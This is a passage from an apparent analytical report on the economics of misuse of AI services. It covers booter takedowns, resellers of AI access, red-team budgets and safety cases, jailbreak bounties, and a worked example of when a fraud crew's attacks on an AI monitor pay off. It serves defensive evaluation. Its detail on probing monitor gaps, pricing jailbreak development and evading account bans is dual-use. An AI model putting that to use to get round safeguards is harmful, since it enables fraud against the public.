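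On December 19, 2018, the FBI seized the domains of 15 booters. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) compared traffic at an Internet exchange and two Internet providers in the 30 days before and after the seizure, then repeated the test with 40 days. Booters often send small requests with a forged return address to badly configured servers, known as reflectors, which send much larger replies to the victim. Requests to one type of reflector fell to 22.5 percent of their earlier level at the exchange and to about 7 percent at one of the providers.

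Neither the number of attacks on victims nor the number of victims fell significantly. Kopp and colleagues explain that the reflectors were still online for other attackers to use. One of the seized booters also came back quickly at an address its operators had registered six months earlier, and existing customers could log in with their old passwords. Vu and colleagues summarize results from other researchers who used decoy reflectors to count attacks and did find a fall, which lasted a few weeks. An AI developer that closes a reseller's accounts should likewise count harmful answers rather than suspicious sign-ups.

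The second campaign was much larger. On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating. In May 2023 it seized 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which it had seized before. Vu and colleagues used four sources to count attacks before and after the December seizures.

| Source | Attacks per week before | Attacks per week after | Simple fall | Fall after allowing for trend and season |
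|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (decoy reflectors) | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
| AmpPot (decoy reflectors) | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
| Netscout (customers' alerts, for the type of attack booters usually sell) | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| Counters on the booters' own websites | 55 million | 45 million | 18% | 13% |

The last column converts the researchers' regression coefficients into percentages. These are less precise than they look, since the Hopscotch estimate is compatible with a fall of anywhere from 3 to 62 percent. But all four falls were statistically significant, and four different methods are unlikely to share the same error.

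The fall lasted about six weeks at most. Even that may overstate the effect of the police seizures, because attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of the four sources had recorded a significant fall the previous December, when there were no seizures. The second wave of seizures had no statistically significant effect in any of the sources.

### Where the booters' customers went

Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave came back, with a median of 42 hours. Those times measure only how long the websites took to reappear. The new sites attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the old ones had, and months later many booters were still operating far below their earlier level. An evaluator who recorded a replacement time of 19 hours would badly underestimate the damage to the individual businesses.

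The attacks nevertheless recovered, so other booters must have been supplying them. Two major booters, which accounted for more than half of the self-reported attacks, survived both waves, but they didn't absorb the seized sites' customers the way the largest booter had after the 2018 seizures. The growth came from new, small booters. About a quarter of the visitors to the seized sites visited more than one of them, so many customers already knew of other booters.

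The operators also moved away from companies that the police could easily reach. American registrars supplied 88 percent of the domains in the first wave and 69 percent in the second. The numbers are small, but they fit the pattern after the botnet takedowns, when attackers were better prepared the second time.

A short-lived fall in attacks can still be worthwhile if demand is seasonal. Police choose December because booters are busiest when teenagers are home for the holidays. Demand for resold AI access also seems to peak at certain times. Chainalysis found that payments from wallets it suspects are linked to China rise in the days after an American company releases a new model, although it can't confirm why. If resellers need many new accounts in those days, a developer could gain the most by tightening its sign-up checks just after a release.

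### What arrests add

US prosecutors charged six people during the first wave of seizures, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. Because the arrests and seizures happened together, the attack counts don't show the separate effect of each. Vu and colleagues suggest that arrests alone may have little effect in a market with many suppliers, because customers move to competitors.

Arrests may have more effect through fear. On Hack Forums, a large hacking site, members used to say that British police lacked the skill to catch anyone. Five years later, fewer believed that booters were legal or that the police ignored them, and more expected arrests. The sample of posts was small, though, and the NCA had been posting warnings on the forum. Of the 23 booters that never returned, 21 disappeared, and the operators of the other two openly gave up, offering their domains and source code for sale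 or looking for freelance work.

A rough calculation shows why small operators would leave first. Suppose an operator has a 5 percent chance of arrest each year, and an arrest would cost $50,000 in legal fees and lost earnings. The expected cost is $2,500 a year. An operator who clears $2,000 a year from a booter would lose money on average by continuing, but one who clears $60,000 would still profit. Most booters earn very little and a few earn thousands of dollars a month, so this would fit Vu and colleagues' suspicion that takedowns mainly remove the least committed people.

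Police can also make criminals distrust one another. The NCA set up fake booters that warned people who tried to register, and it visited a few of those people in person. The sites received about 7,000 visits in two months around the first wave, though interest died down after roughly a week. Thomas and colleagues describe police who posed as criminals and took control of whole forums. Forums became more secretive in response, and some allegedly put invisible marks on their pages to find out who was leaking them. This makes it harder to interpret a fall in forum activity after an arrest, because the criminals may have quit or just moved somewhere researchers can't read.

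An evaluator can learn more from an arrest that comes weeks before or after any seizure. If similar services run by other people close or raise their prices then, the arrest probably frightened their operators. If only the arrested person's service closes, the arrest mainly removed one supplier.

### Taking resellers of AI access to court

In December 2024, Microsoft filed a civil lawsuit in Virginia against ten unnamed defendants over the activities of a group it calls Storm-2139. The group collected customers' login credentials that had leaked online, used them to get into Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and sold access to others with instructions for producing harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. In February 2025, Microsoft named four of the people it believed responsible, who were in Iran, the UK, Hong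 Kong and Vietnam.

Microsoft says that members of the group responded to the lawsuit by speculating about who the unnamed defendants were, publishing personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, and writing to the lawyers to blame one another. This suggests that the lawsuit damaged trust within the group, which matters when a scheme needs some people to build the tools and others to sell them. It does not show how much misuse the lawsuit prevented or whether the customers found another reseller.

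A lawsuit is slower and more expensive than a ban, so it makes most sense against suppliers who serve many attackers. Suppose a lawsuit costs $500,000 and permanently closes a reseller with 1,000 abusive customers. If half of them give up, the developer has paid $1,000 for each one deterred. If nine tenths find another reseller within a week and the rest give up, the developer has paid $5,000 for each one deterred.

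The resellers that Feldman describes are harder to reach. They advertise openly on GitHub, the Chinese shopping site Taobao and Telegram, and they take payment in yuan. Feldman argues that the US government already has the tools to go after them. It can reach some of the services and accounts they rely on, including GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and the foreign accounts that connect to American models. It can't reach others, such as Taobao, which is unlikely to cooperate because it belongs to Alibaba, one of the companies that US agencies accuse of distilling American models.

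Closing a GitHub page would do a reseller little harm, because it can post another one. The accounts abroad look like a better target. They take work to set up, the American developers can close them without a court order, and the reseller has nothing to sell without them. Legal action could help by identifying the people who register the accounts in bulk, so that the developers can close them all at once.

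### The argument for fixing the system before the model

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris argued that researchers have neglected controls outside the model. Making a model robust, or hard for attackers to fool, usually reduces its accuracy on ordinary inputs, and they think most companies could manage the risk more cheaply in other ways.

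They support this with a simple model. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *p* the fraction of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust one makes mistakes on attacks only as often as on anything else. If all mistakes are equally costly, the robust model is worthwhile only when

*z* < *A* · *p*.

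With 95 percent accuracy and attacks making up 1 percent of inputs, the robust model is worth using only if it lowers accuracy by no more than 0.95 percentage points. This ignores the extra cost of training it.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about costs. If a successful attack does *r* times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the same reasoning gives

*z* < *A* · *p* · *r* / (1 − *p* + *p* · *r*).

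When an attack is 100 times as damaging, the acceptable loss of accuracy rises from 0.95 to about 48 percentage points. Raff and colleagues accept that the damage can differ by orders of magnitude. They recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build on. The large AI developers belong in that last group.

The argument gives developers a better reason to add barriers than to spend less on the monitor. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card or a security key at sign-up, so that getting an account costs an attacker more than fooling the model. They also suggest looking for customers whose behavior doesn't fit what they say about themselves. For example, a translation service user who appears to live in France but asks for many language pairs, none including French, might be trying to copy the model.

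The most expensive case that Raff and colleagues describe involves a Chinese tax office that used facial recognition to approve invoices. Thieves animated stolen photographs to pass the check and took $77 million. Raff and colleagues say that fingerprints would have prevented much of the fraud, and that registering people in person and giving each one a cryptographic key would have been better still. In another of their eight cases, researchers fooled an anti-virus program that anyone could install and study at home, and a more robust model was one of the few practical defenses. The cases show that outside controls are often available, but they don't measure how attackers respond to those controls. The team also relied partly on its own judgment to estimate how likely each kind of attack is.

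### Ranking the controls

The table ranks the controls by strength of evidence, not size of effect. An evaluator can include the effects near the top in the attacker's costs, adjusted for the market in question. For those near the bottom, it is safer to calculate the verdict without them and then check whether including them would change it.

| Control | Best evidence | Effect found | Strength of evidence |
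|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing booters' websites | Four counts of attacks, adjusted for trend and season | Fewer attacks for up to six weeks after the first wave, no clear effect after the second | Strong |
| Complaints about merchant accounts | Test purchases matched with about 170 complaints | Most accounts gone within 30 days, but most sellers found another bank | Strong for closing accounts, moderate for closing businesses |
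| Ads warning potential customers | Comparison between the UK and other countries | No growth in attacks on the UK for six months, mixed results elsewhere | Moderate |
| Rejecting cheap phone numbers | Market prices before and after | Reversed a 30 to 40 percent fall in account prices | Moderate |
| Closing booters' PayPal accounts | Revenue before and after | Lower revenue, then a switch to cryptocurrency | Moderate |
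| Arrests | Forum posts and operators who quit, mixed with the effect of seizures | More fear of arrest and some departures | Weak |
| Lawsuits against AI resellers | The reactions of one group | A seized website and quarrels among members | Weak |
| Identity documents for AI accounts | Reasoning about costs, and resellers' success in avoiding country bans | Unknown | Very weak |

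## Setting the red team's budget, incentives and stopping rule

After estimating an attacker's revenue, costs and speed of adaptation, an evaluator needs a red team that behaves like that attacker. Whether it does depends mostly on its budget, what its members are paid for and when they stop. A procedure published in 2025 covers much of this for attackers who want to cause a disaster, and an evaluator can adapt it to attackers who want money.

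### A safety case for safeguards against misuse

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which helped write it, explains the purpose in its summary, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*: developers need to know how good a red-team result has to be before they can release a model.

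The attacker in this safety case is a novice who has little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000, wants to cause large-scale harm, and works on it for more than two weeks. The developer tests the safeguards in six steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the attacker's work, in the proportions a real attacker would need. The people who build the safeguards don't see the requests.
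2. Red teamers try to get the requests fulfilled, in any order and any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards).
3. For each red teamer, the developer plots the requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards. This is the evasion cost curve.
4. A separate red team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban. The developer adds that time to the first team's curves for every ban they would have received.
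5. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the period tested.
6. Experts estimate how long novices would be willing to keep trying, and the developer uses this to turn the curves into a risk estimate.

Testing account bans separately makes the main results steadier, because red teamers who kept getting banned would have less time to look for weaknesses. Experts also adjust the ban results for illegal ways of getting accounts, which the red team can't use.

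The risk estimate is

risk = *a* · *D* · ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The willingness-to-pay distribution, *f*(*t*), describes how much time different attackers would spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds. Safeguards lower *p*(*t*) by using up the attacker's time. A novice who would send an unguarded model *Q* requests a day would need *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes *E*(*r*) days, the same progress takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days.

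Suppose that ten novices try each year, that each success does $100 million of damage, and that half of the novices give up after 100 days and the rest after 200. Without safeguards, each would send the model ten requests a day. The red team finds that evading the safeguards adds a tenth of a day to each request, so work that would take a novice 50 days without safeguards takes 100.

| | Chance of success in 100 days | Chance of success in 200 days | Expected damage per year |
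|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 1% | 2% | $15 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 4% | 10% | $70 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 1.5% | 4% | $27.5 million |

With safeguards, the assistant adds $12.5 million a year to the expected damage, compared with $55 million without them. The developer can release the assistant with safeguards if $12.5 million is below its limit.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The willingness-to-pay distribution is probably the least reliable input, because it comes from experts' judgments about people who have rarely tried anything of the kind.

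### Changing the attacker's motive

Most of the procedure still works for an attacker who wants money, but several of its assumptions do not.

| Part of the procedure | Novice who wants large-scale harm | Attacker who works for profit |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of effort | Days | Dollars, including the value of the attacker's time |
| Limit on effort | Experts' estimate of the attacker's determination | Expected revenue |
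| What success brings | One disaster | Many small payments |
| Requests | A fixed number per day, the same as to an unguarded model | As many as are profitable, leaving out those that are easier to do another way |
| Number of attackers | Fixed | Higher when the attack pays better |
| Cost of a ban | Time | Time, the account and any unused credit |

The limit on effort is the most useful change, because the evaluator can calculate it from evidence about revenue. Willingness to pay still varies among attackers. If four fifths are newcomers who could earn at most $200 extra by using the model, and the rest are established sellers who could earn $5,000 extra, safeguards that cost $1,000 to evade will deter only the newcomers.

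An attacker who works for profit can also benefit from far more answers than the novice in the safety case. There, the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours or whenever a red teamer has gotten three requests fulfilled, whichever comes first, because experts judge that a novice could not use more than three answers a day. A fraudster might make money from 3,000, so an evaluator who kept this rule would patch each vulnerability long before the modeled attacker had finished exploiting it. The exercise should instead use the developer's real patching speed.

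The developer also gets less warning with fraud. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak and found that risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices needed that long to make progress. They concluded that a developer could safely take a month to respond. Fraud has no such delay, because a scammer can earn money on the first day.

### What the modeled attacker may spend

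The evaluator needs two budgets, one for the exercise and one for the modeled attacker. A tester who earns $100 an hour and works for 40 hours costs the developer $4,000. If the modeled attacker's time is worth $5 an hour, the same work costs the attacker only $200. The evaluator should record the $200 in a separate ledger of the attacker's costs and subtract only those costs when calculating the attacker's profit. Using the $4,000 instead would make the attack seem 20 times as expensive as it is.

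To set the ledger's spending limit, the evaluator can start from the high end of the revenue estimate. An attacker who could net $4,000 more a month with this model than with a substitute, and who expects a jailbreak to last two months, should spend at most $8,000 on evasion. Many newcomers don't have $8,000, so it is worth running a second version in which the attacker quits after losing $500.

Testers should be able to buy as many accounts as they like, at the current market price for the quantity the attacker would need. Fixing the number makes sense only when supply is limited, for example because each account requires a different person's passport. When an account is banned, the evaluator can use Clymer and colleagues' method, letting the tester continue and recording the cost of the lost account and the wait for a new one. The tester should continue on an account with no history, as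 a real attacker would, because a monitor that still had the old flags would catch the tester too easily.

A red-team exercise that is too short can make a vulnerable model look secure. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, though testers eventually broke every system. A four-hour exercise would have found no jailbreaks in the improved models. But seven hours of expert work at $100 an hour costs $700, which would deter a newcomer who hopes to earn $200 but not a seller who expects $5,000.

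The budget should include computing power for improving the attacker's tools. Wei reports in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that less than $36 of computing raised an AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40 percent. The gains varied significantly with whether the effects of earlier actions persisted. These effects usually persist on an AI service because flags build up on an account, so the evaluator should clear an account's history after a ban but not after every attempt.

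When comparing two monitors or two methods of attack, the evaluator should keep the budget the same. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) does this by giving competing techniques the same number of queries. For a profit-based test, equal spending is a better rule, because only some queries put an account at risk.

### Paying the red team

Clymer and colleagues suggest paying contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for raising the estimated risk, and paying bounty hunters only for requests they get fulfilled. Red teamers should not own shares in the developer, since they might then prefer not to delay a release. The developer also drops contractors who do much worse than the others, to keep the rest from losing interest.

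The bonus should depend on the profit in the ledger, so that testers have the same reasons as a profit-seeking attacker to avoid bans and expensive accounts. A share of the profit from a petty crime would hardly motivate a professional tester, so the evaluator might pay $10 for every $1 of modeled profit. Testers still need the flat wage because their time is worth more than the attacker's.

A bonus that can't fall below zero encourages gambling. A tester whose ledger already shows a $400 loss has no reason to save accounts, and may use up 50 of them on an attack that is unlikely to work and that no real attacker would pay for. One remedy is to set aside part of the tester's fee at the start and deduct losses from it.

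There is good evidence that pay affects what testers find. In July 2024, Google raised its top reward for reporting a security flaw from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, found that reports of exceptional quality then rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, while the average reward for them rose 2.6-fold. The number of reported flaws that Google rated high or critical in severity rose by only 55 percent, although their average reward more than tripled. Two Google programs that kept their old rewards saw no significant change. Other causes are possible, but many of the extra flaws probably existed before the rewards went up, when nobody found it worthwhile to look for them.

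The higher rewards attracted a few very productive newcomers, though not more newcomers overall, and led experienced researchers to look for more valuable flaws. A developer that wants a better red team may therefore gain more by doubling the pay than by doubling the number of people.

### When to stop

The red team should stop when the next attempt no longer pays, which means that

chance of success × value of a success < cost of the next attempt

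for every method it could try. The cost includes what the attacker could have earned elsewhere in the same time.

An average cost per success can hide the point at which an attacker should stop. *TRACE* (2026) calculates the cost of a successful jailbreak by dividing average spending per request by the success rate. A red team that spends $2 on each of 1,000 requests and gets 40 fulfilled has paid $50 per success. If each success is worth $60, the total profit is $400. But if 35 of the successes came from the first 500 requests, those requests made $1,100 and the other 500 lost $700. A sensible attacker would have stopped about halfway, so the evaluator should use the profit at the best point on the evasion cost curve, not at its end. The cost-aware score in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* would not reveal this loss, because in its experiments extra steps lower the score for a success by at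 most 20 percent.

The red team doesn't know the chance of success in advance and has to infer it from failures. If an attempt costs 10 cents and a success is worth $10, the method has to work more than 1 percent of the time to be profitable. About 300 failures in a row would show with 95 percent confidence that it works less often than that, and would cost $30. If an attempt costs $1, the method has to work more than 10 percent of the time, so about 30 failures in a row would be enough, again for $30. Ruling out a method therefore costs roughly three times the value of one success, if the attempts are independent.

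Success should be valued differently when an attacker is searching for a reusable jailbreak, because one discovery can pay for months of work. If an attacker has a 2 percent chance per hour of finding a jailbreak that would earn $2,000, searching earns an average of $40 an hour. If the chance is 0.2 percent, the average is $4, and an attacker who could earn $5 an hour elsewhere should quit.

Testers must be free to switch methods, and to do a step by hand or with another model. If the evaluator assigns each tester one method, the exercise only shows when that method stops being profitable, which may be long before an attacker would give up. Testers should also continue after their first success, because the profit depends on how many more requests they can make before the developer fixes the problem. If the exercise runs out of money or time while attempts are still profitable, the evaluator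 should report that, even if the attack has lost money overall so far.

### A program that learns from profit

Human red teams are expensive, and a developer can't hire a new one every time it adjusts its monitor. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that learns only from what it earns, so nobody had to label any message as an attack. They had GPT-5.2 play four simple economic games against six AI models, including itself. A program wrote variations of the attacker's instructions, tried each in several games, kept the variations that earned the most and repeated the process.

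In the bargaining game, two players divide 100 points. Each has costs of 30, so a deal leaves 40 points of profit to share. If they don't agree, both get zero. The attacker earned an average of 20 to 22 points before the search and 39 to 65 afterward. Any deal that gives the attacker more than 40 points of profit leaves the other player worse off than refusing. The attacker's messages mostly looked like negotiation, so a monitor that checked only for known jailbreaks could easily have missed them.

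The attacker's profit was a poor guide to the victim's loss. The attacker earned slightly less against GPT-5.2 than against Kimi-K2 (39.1 points versus 42.4), but GPT-5.2 lost 13.1 points per game and Kimi-K2 only 2.4. These averages imply that about a third of the games against GPT-5.2 ended without a deal, while the deals it accepted were much worse. An evaluator should record the harm from each success as well as the attacker's earnings.

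The researchers also had each model write itself short rules based on its worst games. With these rules, every model made a profit on average in the bargaining game against the same attacker. Early results suggest that the rules also work against newly trained attackers in most cases, but not all.

To test a monitor this way, an evaluator would need to subtract the cost of requests, accounts and bans from the score, because attempts were free in the games. Someone would also have to decide what a phishing email or a piece of code is worth, whereas the games calculated each player's profit exactly. The program will exploit any mistake in that valuation. For example, it will learn to collect broken code if the grader gives credit for code that looks right but doesn't run.

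### Calculating the attacker's best response

In simple cases, an evaluator can work out what an attacker would do without staging an attack. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues did this for spam in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). In their model, the spammer finds the cheapest changes that would get a message past the filter, and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth. The filter's designer predicts which messages the spammer will change and adjusts the filter accordingly. In simulated attacks using real email, the adjusted filter did much better than an ordinary one.

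Strategic classification, a term from a 2016 paper by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, extends the idea to anyone who changes their behavior to get a better decision, such as a person who opens new credit cards to improve a credit score. The developer chooses a rule, and each person then picks the behavior that maximizes

value of passing × (1 if the rule passes them, 0 if not) − cost of changing.

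Suppose a monitor gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and flags scores above 60. Lowering a score by one point costs the attacker a cent of labor, and a request that passes is worth 15 cents. The attacker will disguise requests that score between 60 and 75 and give up on those that score higher. By lowering the threshold to 45, the developer could stop every request that scored above 60 before being disguised, but the monitor would also flag honest customers' requests that score between 45 and 60. If an AI tool cut the cost of disguise to a tenth of a cent per point, the attacker could afford to disguise a request that scored 100, and no threshold would remove the profit.

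This kind of calculation is easy to do and shows how a change in prices would affect the monitor. Its weakness is that the evaluator has to know a lot. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer and the designer each knew everything about the other. A modern monitor judges the meaning of a whole conversation, so there is no fixed price for lowering its score, though red-team results can give a rough estimate.

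| Attacker in the test | Most useful for | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid people | Finding new methods | Good pay and an accurate ledger | Expensive, and skill varies |
| Program scored by profit | Retesting after each change to the monitor | A reliable value for each answer | Exploits mistakes in scoring |
| Calculated best response | Comparing thresholds and penalties | Known costs and a simple rule | Leaves out methods the evaluator didn't think of |

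A developer could use the calculation to choose which settings to test, run the program on those, and hire people to attack the best one. The developer can then add any new methods these people find to the program's starting instructions.

### What bounties reveal about the cost to break

A developer can also use a market to estimate how strong its safeguards are. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, defines a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. In his example, a system that costs $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, unless the thief can use the same break ten or more times. This exception applies to reusable jailbreaks.

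Schechter uses rewards to bound the cost to break a system. If someone sells a working break for $5,000, the cost is at most $5,000, since a criminal could have bought it for the same price. To show that the cost is at least $5,000, the developer offers that amount for every new vulnerability and fixes each one until the reports stop. Raising the reward gradually saves money, because a tester who waits too long for a higher reward may lose it to somebody else.

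In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) treats the scheme as an auction and finds several ways it can go wrong. Testers who expect little reward may not take the time to learn the product. They can also collude to hold back reports until the reward rises. A tester who has collected the reward may also sell the flaw to criminals, who can use it until it is fixed. Ozment suggests starting with a high reward to attract testers and withholding part of the payment if attackers use the flaw before it is fixed.

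OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to all five of its biological safety questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 and made the program ongoing. An unclaimed $50,000 reward for the first success would not prove that breaking the model costs $50,000, because ten equally skilled testers competing for it could each expect at most $5,000 on average, so none should do $10,000 worth of work.

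Skilled people may also stay away. OpenAI admits only vetted applicants and makes them sign nondisclosure agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that such agreements deter capable testers and that developers grade submissions by standards they don't publish. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has an interest in how they treat outside testers, but his objection applies to any closed program. An unclaimed reward shows only that nobody who took part found and reported a jailbreak that met the conditions. A fraudster doesn't have to meet those conditions, since a jailbreak that works only on scam messages is enough.

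A reward that someone has claimed is better evidence, though it may understate what a criminal would have to pay. Some testers work partly for recognition, and many who would sell a jailbreak to the developer for $5,000 would refuse to sell it to a gang at any price.

An estimate of search cost doesn't depend on which red teamers choose to take part. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks alone at $24 for Grok 4.5. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it estimates that finding one in any field, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000. These search costs are not market prices, and they don't account for bans or how long a jailbreak would last.

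### How a badly run test gives itself away

The testers' skill can change the result more than any other choice. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each model, then 500 combinations that experts had assembled. The random ones included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the experts' included 385 and 231. The expert combinations therefore succeeded about 12 times as often on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. But experts and random search did best in largely the same fields, so even unskilled testers can show where a monitor is weakest, though not how cheaply an expert would get through.

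To tell whether a red team failed because the monitor is good or because the testers are bad, the evaluator can also have the team test an old version of the monitor with a known weakness. A team that misses the weakness lacks either skill or motivation. Doubling the bonus for half the team can help show which, because unskilled testers will still fail even when motivated.

| Mistake | How it shows | Effect on the result |
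|---|---|---|
| Pay too low | Few attempts, and many more successes after a raise | Monitor looks too strong |
| Free accounts | Testers open more accounts than the attacker could afford | Monitor looks too weak |
| No penalty for bans | Test accounts last for far fewer requests than real attackers' accounts | Ban costs look too high, or the monitor too weak if nobody counts them |
| Testers more skilled than the attacker | They succeed in ways that never appear in the developer's records of abuse | Evasion looks too cheap |
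| Testers less skilled than the attacker | They fail while criminals are selling working access or jailbreaks | Evasion looks too expensive |

These signs can mislead. Attackers may already be using a method undetected even if it never appears in the developer's records, so the evaluator should search old logs for it before deciding that the testers were too skilled. Newcomers can also buy a jailbreak from someone more capable, so the evaluator should let less skilled testers buy, with legal approval, anything on sale to the attacker and record the price in the ledger.

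If the evaluator discovers after the exercise that testers got their accounts for free, adding the market price to the ledger corrects the recorded spending, but the testers still acted as if accounts were free. Had they paid $5 for each account, they might have worked more carefully, lost fewer accounts and made a profit where the corrected ledger shows a loss. When the added cost changes the verdict, the evaluator should repeat that part of the exercise and charge testers for accounts from the start.

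## A worked example from attacker accounts to test verdict

A red team records what an attack costs and how often the monitor catches it. The evaluator then has to work out whether the attack is profitable. This section works through that calculation for a crew that uses an AI model to write fraudulent messages. The crew's numbers are all invented.

### Profit per attempt and the break-even catch rate

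The crew earns *v* = $0.50 from each request the model fulfills. Each attempt costs *c* = $0.02 in labor and model access, whether or not it works. An account costs *a* = $0.50, and the developer closes it the first time the monitor flags a request. The monitor's catch rate is *p*.

With probability 1 − *p*, the attempt succeeds and brings in *v*. With probability *p*, the monitor flags it, and the crew earns nothing and has to buy another account. On average,

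profit per attempt = *v*(1 − *p*) − *c* − *ap*.

Setting the profit to zero and solving for *p* gives

break-even catch rate = (*v* − *c*) / (*v* + *a*).

For this crew, that is 0.48 / 1.00, or 48 percent. If the price of an account rises to $5, perhaps because the developer starts checking identity documents, it falls to 0.48 / 5.50, or about 8.7 percent.

| Catch rate | Attempts per account | Profit per attempt, $0.50 accounts | Profit per attempt, $5 accounts |
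|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | $0.43 | $0.205 |
| 10% | 10 | $0.38 | −$0.07 |
| 30% | 3.3 | $0.18 | −$1.17 |
| 50% | 2 | −$0.02 | −$2.27 |

A monitor that catches only 30 percent of harmful requests would ruin a crew that pays $5 per account, while one that catches 45 percent would still leave a small profit for a crew that pays 50 cents.

The red team has to make enough attempts to show whether the monitor's catch rate is above or below the break-even rate. If the monitor flags 60 of 200 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 24 to 37 percent, which excludes the break-even rate at either account price. If it flags only 20, the interval runs from about 7 to 15 percent. That includes 8.7 percent, the break-even rate for $5 accounts, so the test doesn't show whether a crew using them would make money. Telling a catch rate of 10 percent from one of 8.7 percent would take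 about 2,000 attempts.

Few developers could close accounts at the first flag. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, an honest customer who sends 100 requests has almost a 10 percent chance of losing the account. Waiting for the third flag cuts that chance to about one in 6,500, if the false flags are independent. They often won't be, since a security researcher's harmless requests may all look suspicious. The crew now loses one account for every three flags, so with $5 accounts the break-even catch rate rises from 8.7 to about 22 percent. The crew would still lose money against a monitor that catches 30 percent. The rest of the example keeps the simpler first-flag rule.

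### When a new method pays for itself

At a 30 percent catch rate, the crew with $5 accounts should stop. It could also look for a better way past the monitor. Suppose that a new method costs $2,000 to develop and cuts the catch rate to 5 percent. The crew then earns $0.205 per attempt, or $205 a day if it makes 1,000 attempts a day, and

payback time = cost of the method / extra profit per day = $2,000 / $205 ≈ 9.8 days.

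If the developer fixes the weakness seven days after the crew first uses it, the crew has earned $1,435 from the method, for a net loss of $565. If the fix takes 14 days, the crew makes a profit of $870. Faster patching can therefore remove the motive to develop the method, even though the method works.

The crew can't know in advance how long a method will last, so it cares about the average. If nine methods out of ten last five days and the tenth lasts 60, the average is 10.5 days and developing methods is slightly profitable. A developer that reported only its typical time of five days would wrongly conclude that developing methods is unprofitable.

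Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, analyze a thief who uses one secret flaw to rob victim after victim. In their model, the flaw is worth

expected profit per use / probability that a use exposes the flaw and leads to a fix.

Doubling the probability that an attempt leads to a fix halves the flaw's value. The crew's method is worth less than $2,000 if that probability is more than about 1 in 9,800. The monitor still flags 5 percent of attempts, so 9,800 attempts produce about 490 flags. Each flag gives the developer a chance to recognize the method before it pays for itself, but the flags don't help if software closes the accounts and nobody checks what they had in common.

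An attacker can respond to fast patching by working faster. Schechter and Smith point out that automated theft from many victims at once may be the only practical kind when fixes come quickly. At 10,000 attempts a day, the crew would recover its $2,000 in about one day. But a sudden surge in requests is easier to notice, and the crew may not be able to turn that many answers into money. The evaluator should calculate the payback in attempts as well as days, because the number of attempts doesn't depend on the crew's speed.

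A red team may find too few jailbreaks to estimate how long they usually last. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variations of each jailbreak and giving each to a different tester, so that one jailbreak yields several measurements.

### How an average catch rate misleads

The formula assumes that the monitor is equally likely to catch every request. Suppose it always catches 30 percent of request types and never catches the rest. A red team that tries every type equally often will report a catch rate of 30 percent, and the formula will predict a loss of $1.17 per attempt with $5 accounts. But the crew will use only the types that the monitor misses. It earns *v* − *c*, or $0.48 per attempt, and the price of accounts hardly matters because the crew never loses one.

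The crew can find the gaps cheaply. If there are ten request types and it tries each once, it loses three accounts worth $15 in total, spends 20 cents on the attempts and earns $3.50 from the seven that work. That leaves it $11.70 behind, which it recovers in 25 more attempts using those seven types.

Research on airport security has dealt with a similar problem. Arnold Barnett, an operations researcher at MIT, co-wrote a model of systems that pick out suspicious passengers for closer screening. Critics worry that terrorists will probe these systems to learn who gets picked, but in the model, the risk involved in probing can itself deter an attack. That argument is more convincing for a terrorist, who might be arrested, than for a fraud crew that loses a $5 account. The suggestion that improving the minimum level of screening for everyone may be the more effective way to reduce attacks carries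 over better. For a monitor, this means improving detection of the request types it catches least often.

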